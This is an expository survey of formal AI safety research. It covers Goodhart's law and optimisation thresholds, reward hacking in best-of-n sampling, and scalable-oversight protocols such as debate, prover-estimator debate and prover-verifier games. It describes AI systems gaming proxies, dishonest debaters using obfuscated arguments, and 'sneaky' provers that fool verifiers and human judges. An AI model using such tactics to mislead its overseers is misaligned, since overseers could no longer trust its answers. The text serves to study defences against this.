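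One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would be evidence that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is only partly convincing, because people may not be able to read and check the model inside such a system. A planner also needs to predict only what affects its plan, while a verifier has to account for every relevant side effect. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs makes them explicit.

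It also allows for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a system that takes one step an hour, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for a year is only about 0.02% if ε is 1 in 1,000, but 99.1% if ε is 1 in a million.

For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitors that check during operation whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, the car switches to a backup system with a more limited safety specification that depends on weaker assumptions. This is Hintikka's "wait and see" strategy again. It works only if the monitor detects the problem while a safe action is still available. In the plant, the monitor would have to identify the wiring before the agent opens a valve.

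## Does every misspecified goal become dangerous at the same level of optimisation?

A verifier takes the safety specification as given, as it does the world model, so its proof is worth little if the specification is wrong. Developers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they usually settle for a *proxy*, something measurable that tends to correlate with it.

Proxies often fail when somebody pursues them hard. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. In its popular form, *Goodhart's law* is that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams. Marks normally reflect what students know, but students under enough pressure may cheat, which raises their marks without teaching them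 anything. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes a standard case from AI, in which a program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly, collecting checkpoint rewards, and never finished the race.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, formulate an extreme version, *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*. It holds that virtually any goal specification leads to human extinction if an agent pursues it to the extreme. They take no position on whether this is true, but set out a typical argument for it:

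1. Attempts to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define formally.
2. A misspecified goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its environment, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on that environment.
4. Restrictions fail against a sufficiently powerful agent, which could work through other people, copy itself or disable the restrictions.

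"Enough" and "sufficiently powerful" may mean different amounts for different goals. The argument therefore supports only a for-all-exists claim.

### Thresholds of 10, 40 and 200

Let D(G, O) mean "pursuing goal G with an amount of optimisation O leads to extinction". O is roughly how thoroughly the agent searches for ways to achieve G. It has no agreed unit, so the numbers below are invented. G ranges over misspecified goals, leaving aside the exceptions that "virtually any" allows.

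| Claim | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Weak form: every goal has some dangerous amount | ∀G ∃O D(G, O) |
| Uniform form: one amount is dangerous for every goal | ∃O ∀G D(G, O) |
| Safe level: one positive amount is safe for every goal | ∃O > 0 ∀G not D(G, O) |

Kovarik, who contrasted the first two, regards the weak form as the conservative one. Suppose three misspecified goals become dangerous at optimisation levels of 10, 40 and 200.

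| Optimisation | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | safe | safe | safe |
| 20 | dangerous | safe | safe |
| 100 | dangerous | dangerous | safe |
| 200 | dangerous | dangerous | dangerous |

Every misspecified goal becomes dangerous at some level of optimisation, so the weak form holds. The uniform form also holds, because all the goals are dangerous at level 200. If goals stay dangerous once they become dangerous, they are also all dangerous at every higher level.

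That condition need not hold, because a stronger agent might find a harmless plan that beats the destructive one. If goal A were dangerous only between 10 and 100, no single amount of optimisation would be dangerous for all three goals, because goal C is safe below 200. The symbolic version of the weak form would still be true, but the verbal version would be false, since goal A would be safe when pursued to the extreme.

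A developer can't work out a safe amount of optimisation from either form alone. A developer who has one of these goals, but doesn't know which, needs to stay below every threshold, which here means below 10. Mistaking 200 for the point where danger begins could be fatal, because two of the three goals are already lethal at 150. But if the goal turns out to be C, a developer who stops at 9 uses less than a twentieth of the optimisation that would have been safe.

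### When there is no largest or smallest threshold

An infinite family of goals may lack a largest threshold, a smallest one or both. The table assumes that danger never recedes.

| Thresholds | Weak form | Uniform form | Safe level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 40, 200 | true | true, from 200 | true, below 10 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, ... | true | false | true, below 1 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... | true | true, from 1 | false |
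| Both infinite lists together | true | false | false |

If developers could keep improving a specification and each improvement allowed more optimisation, thresholds would grow without limit. Every specification would still become lethal at some level of optimisation. But for any given level, there would be a specification that is safe at that level, so the uniform form fails. Developers might still not find that specification in time.

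If the thresholds shrink towards zero, every positive level of optimisation is dangerous for some goal. The only level that is safe for every goal is zero, which means not running the agent.

In a footnote, Kovarik considers the objection that the weak form already implies the uniform one, because one can take the largest of the thresholds. Kovarik accepts this unless the maximum is infinite, and compares it to uniform continuity on a closed interval. (Compactness would rule out an infinite maximum if each goal's threshold also worked for all sufficiently similar goals.) But Kovarik adds that what matters is the *smallest* amount of optimisation that is dangerous for a given goal, not the maximum across goals. Thresholds of 198, 199 and 200 have the same maximum as 10, 40 and 200, but they let a developer apply about twenty times as much optimisation before any goal becomes dangerous.

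### A quantitative law

Kovarik therefore wants a *quantitative* version of Goodhart's law, which would relate the goal specification and the amount of optimisation to how good the outcome is. For each goal, it would show how much optimisation it takes before more stops helping, before the result is worse than with no optimisation, and before it causes extinction. If these three points lie at 10, 40 and 200, people may notice the decline and improve the goal in time, but if they lie at 198, 199 and 200, there is hardly any warning.

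Current formal models are far from covering extinction, but some locate the first two points. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies *best-of-n sampling*, in which a language model writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest score from a reward model. The amount of optimisation is n. The paper calls the point beyond which true quality declines the *hacking threshold*.

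In one experiment, they made the score misleading only for the highest-scoring answers. A simplified version can be solved by hand. Rank all possible answers by score, from 0 to 1, and suppose that an answer's true quality equals its rank, except that a share s at the very top is worthless. The average quality of the returned answer is then

n/(n + 1) · (1 − s)ⁿ⁺¹.

This is highest when n is the largest whole number not above 1/√s.

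| Worthless share at the top | Best n | Average quality at that n | Worse than a single random answer from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 0.62 | n = 14 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.81 | n = 69 |
| 0.1% | 31 | 0.94 | n = 693 |

A flaw that is 100 times rarer allows about ten times as many samples. The thresholds grow without limit as the flaw gets rarer, so no single n is too large for every flawed score. The gap between the two points also widens, which gives a tester who checks true quality more warning. If more than a quarter of the answers are worthless, even n = 2 does harm.

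Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of sampling methods, true quality changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. This allows four patterns: quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. In the third, the harm recedes with further optimisation, and in the fourth, the threshold is at the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise notes that an exploit can be present before any optimisation. To find the threshold, Khalaf and colleagues need samples of the true reward, for example from a more expensive judge. That is feasible for chatbot answers, but not for a threshold that can only be found by crossing it and causing extinction.

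Thresholds also depend on the method of optimisation. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a variant of best-of-n whose performance never declines as the number of samples grows. Its ideal version picks at random among the answers that score above a cutoff. In the example with a 5% flaw, picking from the top 20% gives an average quality of 0.66, which is higher than best-of-n reaches at its peak. But a cutoff that is too strict is still dangerous, because picking from the top 5% would return only worthless answers.

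### Conditions under which proxies fail

Some imperfect proxies do not become harmful at any level of optimisation. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) treat a proxy as the sum of the true goal and an error, and model stronger optimisation as keeping only cases where the proxy exceeds a higher threshold m. If the goal and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 1, the average value of the goal among the selected cases is about 0.8m for large m, so it rises without limit as m increases.

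In their other example, the error has a *heavy tail* (extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution), and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. The goal then falls towards its minimum as the bar rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already proved that the tail of the error is critical. These results describe the limit of extreme optimisation, so they bear on the weak form and don't supply a safe level. The outcome also depends on the method. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that, under a condition on how common extreme rewards are, best-of-n sampling avoids a severe failure that can occur in the usual form of training with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

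Karwowski and colleagues tested how often proxies fail in small simulated environments. In 19.3% of their experiments, true reward rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy increased.

They also prove a version of the claim a developer needs: one stopping point is safe for *every* true reward within a given angle of the proxy. They treat reward functions as vectors and measure misspecification by the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Given a proxy and a maximum angle θ, training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour drops below sin θ times the highest possible rate, or half that rate for 30 degrees. In the experiments, this rule prevented every decline, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee does not apply if the true reward lies outside the angle.

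Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which almost any fixed goal that scores only outcomes is catastrophic for a capable enough agent. "Catastrophic" here means an expected value below some threshold V, which is at most what an agent ignorant of both its environment and people's wishes could achieve. To reach V under full optimisation, the goal must contain at least

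(1/p) · KL(V ‖ v)

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome, and v is slightly above the value of optimising an arbitrary goal. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v.

With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or under 300 kilobytes, which any developer could supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive, because an outcome is an entire future history and any particular history is very rarely attainable. But the theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. They extend the theorem to groups of equally good outcomes. If one group, such as those in which the agent stays switched off, is attainable almost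 everywhere, p is close to 1 and the bound falls to 2.3 bits. They argue that grouping would not help much, assuming that the outcomes in a group are equally attainable.

Their other main result, "Goldilocks' Law", concerns limited optimisation. Under a mild condition, for every information budget, optimising some goal within that budget to some positive level beats the ignorant agent. The level may depend on both the budget and the goal, so the theorem doesn't provide one level that is safe for every goal. No such level exists if the goal can be the exact opposite of what people want, because optimising that goal at all does harm.

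### What a sceptic and a pessimist must each show

The weak form can be true even if there is no actual danger. If no agent can optimise beyond 5, the goals with thresholds of 10, 40 and 200 are all harmless in practice. People might also choose goals that don't encourage unlimited optimisation, or repair each goal in time. Kovarik and colleagues say in a footnote that someone sceptical of AI risk can therefore accept the weak form.

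The sceptic still has to show that the systems people build will stay below the thresholds of those systems' goals. That requires an upper limit on achievable optimisation that is below a lower limit on the thresholds. Alternatively, the sceptic can argue that the goals in use are among the exceptions to "virtually any", such as the goal of shutting down immediately.

A pessimist can argue that disaster is coming without the uniform form, because one system that passes the threshold of its own goal before anyone stops it is enough to cause one. But anyone who claims that every misspecified AI system above a certain level of optimisation would be lethal, whoever builds it, needs the uniform form and must also show that this level is achievable.

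Maier and colleagues argue the pessimist's case. Since nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, they conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation, for instance by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin. But a margin has to be measured from something. A developer who doesn't know whether the thresholds start at 10 or at 200 cannot tell whether a limit of 50 is safe. The developer doesn't need the exact threshold, but does need a positive number known to lie below it, which Maier and colleagues don't provide. They also consider it plausible that strong optimisation is harmful by default, because a proxy for human preferences leaves so many things unconstrained. But they say nobody can check this directly, because the tail of the error is as inaccessible as the true goal.

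## AI debate: is one honest strategy enough against every opponent?

The closer a proxy is to the true goal, the further developers can optimise it before it fails. The proxy is often people's ratings of an AI system's answers, and people cannot reliably rate what they cannot check. *Scalable oversight* is the attempt to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly, such as a change to thousands of lines of code.

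In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed setting two AI systems against each other. Both answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and whatever one system wins, the other loses.

In their example, two debaters argue about where to go on holiday, one for Alaska and the other for Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears one line of argument, chosen by two opponents who each want to win, instead of every fact about both places.

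The same method can settle questions too large for the judge to check directly. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The opponent asks for counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the two counts add up to the false total, at least one of them is also wrong, and the opponent picks that half. After 20 halvings only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

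Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, a fast judge can settle every problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the judge needs to read only 33 bits for a calculation with 2³⁰, or about a billion, logic gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, the other uses 30 bits to name a gate whose output is wrong, and the judge reads three more bits to check that gate.

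A debater's strategy is a rule for answering whatever the opponent says. The exists-for-all claim is that one honest strategy wins against every opponent, while the for-all-exists claim allows the winning honest strategy to be different for each opponent.

When debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge follows fixed rules, "every dishonest opponent loses to some honest strategy" is equivalent to "one honest strategy beats every dishonest opponent." The debate is then a finite game in which both sides see every move, so one side has a strategy that always wins. If every dishonest strategy loses to some honest one, the side with the winning strategy must be the honest side. Real debaters have limited computing power, so a winning strategy may exist that neither of them can carry out.

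### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that in debates between people, a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can find the mistake. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Their simplest illustration uses a 2,048-bit number N that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests show that N is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that N is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none from X up to the square root of N. The honest debater knows that one of these two statements is false but cannot tell which, because anyone who could reliably answer such questions could factor N.

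The smaller factor can have up to 1,024 bits, so it takes about 1,024 halvings to reach a single number, and a debater who guesses each time has about one chance in 2¹⁰²⁴ of ending at the factor. For every such N, there is a series of replies that wins by naming the half with the factor each time. The function that gives these replies exists, but nobody is known to be able to compute it.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect factoring to be a problem for debate, because the honest side could explain why a proof of the primality test is easier to check than a search for factors. They were more worried by their physics debates, where, as far as they could tell, every question they studied allowed a dishonest argument that a judge could not distinguish from an honest one. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a long argument, a debater who vouches for every step, and an opponent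 who says that some step must be wrong but cannot find it. A step checked at random is nearly always correct, even in the dishonest argument.

They concluded that debate can be trusted when the argument is either short enough for a random search to find a mistake or robust enough to fail only if many steps are wrong. Later protocols rely on one or the other.

### Honest strategies that come first

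Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require the stronger quantifier order by definition. A protocol consists of an honest debater A who argues for "yes", an honest debater B who argues for "no", and a judge. All three strategies are fixed before the question arrives. The protocol must have two properties:

- *Completeness*: if the right answer is yes, then against every opponent B′, the judge accepts A's case with probability at least c, which is above one half.
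- *Soundness*: if the right answer is no, then for every opponent A′ that B faces, the judge accepts with probability at most s, which is below one half.

The opponents may have unlimited computing power. The honest debaters must finish in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows at most as a power of the question's length. The judge must finish in far less time than the honest debaters.

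This is possible because the debaters write everything out. Suppose a task takes a million steps and a person could check any one of them. The debater who defends the result lists all million steps. The honest critic repeats the work, compares the two lists and points to the first difference, and the judge checks only that step. Unlimited computing power doesn't help a liar, because any false step fails the check.

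People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat human answers as random. The number of human judgements then depends on a constant K. If the chance of each human answer changes by at most some amount, the chance of a final "yes" changes by at most K times that amount. The honest side wins each debate with probability at least 3/5, and would win a majority of 101 independent debates about 98% of the time.

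The number of human judgements grows with K², not with the length of the task. But with the published constants, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million judgements even when K = 1, so the theorem is much more informative about how the number grows than about how many judgements a developer would need.

The larger problem is the length of the written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may reach a conclusion in a few steps of its own, while an argument that a person could check would be too long to produce. The debaters then have to break the problem into parts and explore only some of them, which makes obfuscation possible again.

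### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask the critic to find the mistake. They first published the protocol in 2025 and corrected its main theorem in July 2026. One AI system, the *prover*, answers a question and defends the answer. The other, the *estimator*, only gives probabilities:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes.
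2. The prover breaks the claim into q subclaims. The estimator gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 on that subclaim for d rounds. In each round, the prover earns a reward if it correctly predicted how the estimator's new probabilities would differ from the old one. Human judgement settles the last round.

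Suppose a dishonest prover claims that N is prime because none of ten intervals contains a factor. The estimator replies that exactly one of the ten statements is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% probability of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the statement is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. A prover that cannot locate the factor therefore gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 on average from this obfuscated argument.

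The same reply can cause trouble for an honest prover. Suppose all ten statements are true and the conclusion needs all ten. A dishonest estimator can again say that exactly one is false, which would make the conclusion false, even though each of its probabilities is off by only 0.1. The prover can expose only that small error, and the error can shrink further over several rounds of such arguments.

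The protocol therefore favours arguments that don't depend on every detail. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim is misjudged with probability at most ε, the conclusion is misjudged with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten statements has ρ = 10.

The July 2026 correction changed this definition. The earlier version limited errors in *conditional* probabilities, such as the probability of the tenth statement given the other nine. The corrected version limits errors in *marginal* probabilities, which concern each statement on its own. The estimator that assigns probability 1 to "exactly one is false" has marginal probabilities that are off by only 0.1, but given that the first nine statements are true, it assigns the tenth a probability of 0, which is an error of 1. A definition based on conditional probabilities counts this as a large error and does not account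 for the possibility that small, coordinated errors overturn a conclusion.

### One prover for all estimators, one estimator for each prover

The main theorem, Theorem 6.1, has a different quantifier order in each half.

| | Order | Which questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Completeness** | There is an honest prover such that for every estimator, however powerful, the prover earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average | All but a share 2γ |
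| **Soundness** | For every prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's reward to (share of right answers)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η | On average over all questions |

Completeness requires that the prover can answer every subquestion its argument raises and that the argument is ρ-stable. Each condition may fail on a share γ of questions. Soundness requires neither condition. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol may reject it, but this doesn't help a dishonest prover get a false claim accepted.

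With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an honest prover earns at least 1/256 on nearly every question. A prover that is right 90% of the time earns at most 0.9/256 + η on average against the estimator built for that prover. The honest prover therefore earns more on average if η is small enough.

The soundness proof builds the estimator from the prover:

1. Fix the prover. Start with an estimator that gives every combination of answers the same probability.
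2. Look for a test, computed with the prover's own abilities, that can tell the estimator's probabilities from the true answers on average.
3. If there is one, shift the probabilities in the direction that makes the test less successful, and repeat.
4. Stop when no such test is left. A standard theorem on gradient descent limits how many shifts this can take.

The finished estimator is a circuit that queries the prover many times, so the proof has to start from a specific prover. The prover also determines which subquestions come up. An estimator that gives good probabilities for a prover that hides mistakes in a program's tests may give poor ones for a prover that hides them in the documentation.

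Nobody could run this construction, because step 2 requires the true answers. It proves that a suitable estimator exists, but training has to find one another way.

Randomising doesn't automatically restore the stronger order here, although it did for the guard at the two gates. By the minimax theorem, one lottery over estimators would achieve the bound against every prover if, for every lottery over provers, some estimator achieved it. Theorem 6.1 guarantees such an estimator only for one known prover at a time, not for a lottery over provers.

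Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore state the result for training as a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to the best strategy it can, given that the other will see it and reply optimally. Here the prover commits first and the estimator replies. In every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, provided that its arguments are answerable and stable on all but a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of them.

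For ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and three rounds, the prover is right more than 95% of the time, but only if each condition fails on at most one question in 25,600. The proved limit on the estimator's size is also large, because it includes the factors 1/η², about 655 million here, and 2³ᑫ, about a billion for ten subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's. The two grow comparably when q, d and η stay fixed, but the bound doesn't show that the estimator would be practical for a developer.

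### A critic that works against every prover

Three of the researchers found the error in the 2025 theorem, and they and Jonah Brown-Cohen also published a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator with a critic that follows one fixed rule. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and states which are true. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in the subclaims, and the prover loses at once if the sensitivity exceeds ρ. Otherwise, the critic picks one subclaim at random and the debate continues on that subclaim. After d rounds, a person judges the remaining subclaim.

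Suppose the prover claims that most of 900 published studies support a modelling assumption, and lists 600 as supporting it. If the conclusion is false, at most 450 studies support the assumption, so the prover is wrong about at least 150 of the 600. A critic that picks one of the 600 at random therefore finds a false subclaim with probability at least 1/4.

The sensitivity is 4, the inverse of this probability. In general, the critic gives each subclaim a weight such that every set of mistakes that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the *fractional block sensitivity*. Here each of the 600 studies gets a weight of 1/150, so the sum is 4. Li and colleagues prove that an argument's sensitivity is at most ρ exactly when it is ρ-stable, so the two protocols handle the same class of problems.

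| Prover's argument | Mistakes that overturn it | Chance that one random check finds a mistake | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of 900 studies agree, and a majority is enough | 150 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies agree, and a majority is enough | 1 | 1/50 | 50 |
| All 99 steps of a proof are correct, and all are necessary | 1 | 1/99 | 99 |

The critic doesn't need to know which subclaim is false or anything about the prover. If the current claim is false, the next one is false with probability at least 1/ρ. After d rounds, the person at the end sees a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, unless the prover has already lost. This holds for every prover and every question it answers wrongly, so it is an exists-for-all guarantee.

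With sensitivity 4 and three rounds, one debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/64, and repeating it 293 times raises this to at least 99%. An exhaustive check with 900 subclaims per level would cover 729 million final claims. In general, if the chance of missing the lie is to shrink as a power of the question's length n, the number of repetitions must grow as ρᵈ log n, where ρ is the sensitivity and d is the number of rounds. Because this number grows exponentially with d, ten rounds at sensitivity 4 would take about 4.8 million debates to reach 99%.

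Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask for human judgements and cannot see how people reach them. To be right with probability 1 − ε whatever the judgements are, it needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ judgements, or 63 in the example with ε = 1%. In the proof, an adversary chooses the answers after seeing the checker. For every checker that asks too few questions, some set of answers misleads it, possibly a different set for each checker. This is enough to refute the claim that one such checker works for all sets of answers.

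The count includes answers that the honest critic predicts for itself. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge may ask only one question, but the debaters have to work through the whole argument, so the protocol doesn't contradict the bound.

### How strong the new guarantee is

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a *dominant strategy*, one that is best whatever the other player does. For honesty to be dominant for the prover, the prover needs an argument with low sensitivity at every level. If the prover has such an argument and the judge makes no mistakes, an honest prover wins every debate against every critic.

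For the critic, the description is only approximately right. If a particular prover always lies about its first subclaim, a critic who knows this catches the lie every time, while one following the random rule may catch it once in 64 debates. After enough repetitions, both critics almost always win. The theorem gives the critic a minimum chance of success that is the same for every prover, which is more useful to a developer who doesn't know how the prover will lie.

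The new guarantee also applies to each question separately, whereas the prover-estimator bound is an average over questions. A prover-estimator debate could therefore reward a dishonest prover on a few questions, provided that the prover does badly enough on the others. If wrong answers to those few questions would be disastrous, the average bound offers little protection.

Neither protocol extends to fragile arguments. A correct proof with 99 necessary steps has sensitivity 99 at a single level, so a prover limited to ρ = 4 would lose if it used that proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and debating only the rest. In a long argument about a security flaw or a legal contract, one wrong detail can matter as much as in a proof, but a computer-checkable version may not be available.

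Random checks can also work with a single AI system. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. Their verifier questions one untrusted prover about a computation that uses human answers. They assume that the result stays the same if at most a share ε of those answers changes. To lie about the result, the prover must then falsify more than that share of the answers, so roughly 1/ε spot checks are likely to find a false one. The hard part is making the prover commit to its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check.

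For ε = 1%, the sensitivity is at most 100, so this is a special case of the condition Li and colleagues use. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover method of this kind works for all computations. If the result depends on every human answer, the verifier has to check them all.

### Why a verifier must commit before the prover

In these protocols, researchers write the judge's rules. *Prover-verifier games* are an attempt to learn the rules. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, train a weak but trusted verifier to answer yes-or-no questions correctly, and a stronger prover to make it say yes whatever the truth. With v for the verifier, p for a prover and f(x) for the right answer to question x, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the goals are:

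- *Completeness*: ∃p ∀x v(x, p(x)) = f(x). Some prover can lead the verifier to the right answer every time.
- *Soundness*: ∀p ∀x, if v(x, p(x)) = 1 then f(x) = 1. No prover can get a yes where the answer is no.

The same verifier appears in both conditions, so a developer needs one verifier that resists every prover. Anil and colleagues compare eight orders in which the players could choose their strategies and learn the question.

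| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| The verifier commits before it sees the question and before the prover commits | Equilibrium is equivalent to completeness and soundness |
| The prover commits first, then the verifier, then the question arrives | The prover gives no useful information |
| Both commit at once, then the question arrives | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| The verifier sees the question before it commits | The verifier chooses the right answer and learns no method of checking |

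The second row follows from the prover's penalty, which is −ln(probability that the verifier answers yes) and becomes very large as that probability approaches zero. Suppose yes is the right answer half the time. If the prover's messages are informative, a verifier that moves second might answer yes with probability 99% when yes is right and 1% when it is wrong, which gives the prover an average penalty of about 2.3. If the messages are uninformative, a verifier that cannot solve the problem alone answers yes half the time, and the penalty is 0.69. A prover that moves first therefore does better by sending uninformative messages.

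When the verifier commits first, it can insist on good evidence, so the prover does best by supplying real evidence wherever it exists. Anil and colleagues prove that if at least one available verifier is complete and sound, the game is at a verifier-first Stackelberg equilibrium exactly when the players have found a complete and sound method of proof.

In both designs, whatever decides the outcome comes before the strategies it judges. In prover-estimator debate, the prover goes first, but the estimator that follows is a critic and doesn't decide the outcome. The rules for rewards and the role of human judgement are fixed before either AI system chooses a strategy.

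Anil and colleagues tested the idea on small images. The verifier had to determine the colour of a plus sign but could see only part of the picture, and the prover told it where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and optimised the prover against it, then optimised the messages directly, as an adaptive attacker would. At least 99% of the verifier's yes answers were still correct, compared with 0% for a verifier trained with a purely helpful prover.

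### The same game with language models

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues applied the method to grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A large language model wrote solutions in either a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role. The helpful role was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced a smaller verifier model, and the sneaky role was rewarded for incorrect solutions that convinced it. Their soundness condition applies to every prover in the same model family. They prove that a verifier-first equilibrium is equivalent to completeness and soundness if the family contains every fixed rule for turning problems into solutions.

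Real language models are only a small part of that family, and training reaches at best an approximate, local equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't apply to the trained verifier. The experiments are better evidence, although they cover only the attacks that Kirchner and colleagues tried. Successive verifiers became harder to fool, and people working under time pressure judged the helpful solutions more accurately as training went on.

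The same people became *worse* at judging the sneaky solutions. Training had improved both the prover that wrote these solutions and the verifier, but the people had received no training. So even if a small verifier model reliably rejects a prover's wrong solutions, the same prover may still fool a human reader.

Training for checkable solutions also reduced accuracy to about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, divide the work between a *solver*, which finds the answer, and a *translator*, which rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. They prove that a verifier-first equilibrium exists exactly when completeness and soundness hold and the translator keeps the solver's answer.

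In their experiment, the solver was right on 57.0% of problems, the translated solutions on 56.9% and an ordinary prover on 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check.

### What training has to achieve

The quantifier order determines which system has to keep up with which during training.

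| Method | Guarantee against a liar | What training must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | One honest critic for every liar | Debaters that can write out and check the full argument |
| Prover-estimator debate | One estimator for each prover | An estimator that adapts whenever the prover changes |
| Sensitivity-based debate | One rule for every prover | A prover that finds arguments with low sensitivity |
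| Prover-verifier game | One verifier for every prover in a class | A verifier that withstands provers trained against it |

In prover-estimator debate, if the prover improves faster than the estimator, it can earn rewards for lies that would not have benefited it against a better estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend several training updates to the estimator for each update to the prover. A developer who later retrains the prover also needs a new estimator, because the old one was good only against the old prover.

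The sensitivity-based critic does not need to be trained alongside the prover, because it only performs a calculation and a random draw. The prover therefore faces the same opponent throughout training. Li and colleagues argue that this makes training much more stable, which is plausible, but they report no training experiments.

A learned verifier should move first, choosing its strategy in anticipation of the prover's best reply, but that reply takes a lot of computation to find. Anil and colleagues instead trained both players towards a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither gains by changing strategy alone. They then froze the verifier and attacked it to see whether it had learned to check proofs. This test is essential because a verifier that ignores the prover can also be part of a Nash equilibrium.

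### The person at the end of the debate

The theorems about debate model human judgement as an *oracle*, a source that answers any sufficiently simple question. The debaters must be able to predict its answers. In most of the theorems, the oracle also always answers a given question the same way, and the right answer to the original question is by definition the one that follows from the oracle's answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) left open what happens if the oracle is wrong on some questions.

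Even rare, random mistakes matter in the sensitivity-based protocol. Suppose the judge errs independently on 1% of final claims. An honest prover would then have about a 95% chance of losing at least one of 293 debates, so a single loss would no longer prove dishonesty. An honest prover would lose about 1% of debates and a dishonest one at least 2.5%, so telling them apart with 99% confidence would take roughly 1,500 debates.

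Barnes and Christiano's experience suggests that 1% is optimistic. In their long physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to favour the honest side, and they thought it was probably unreasonable to expect that much confidence.

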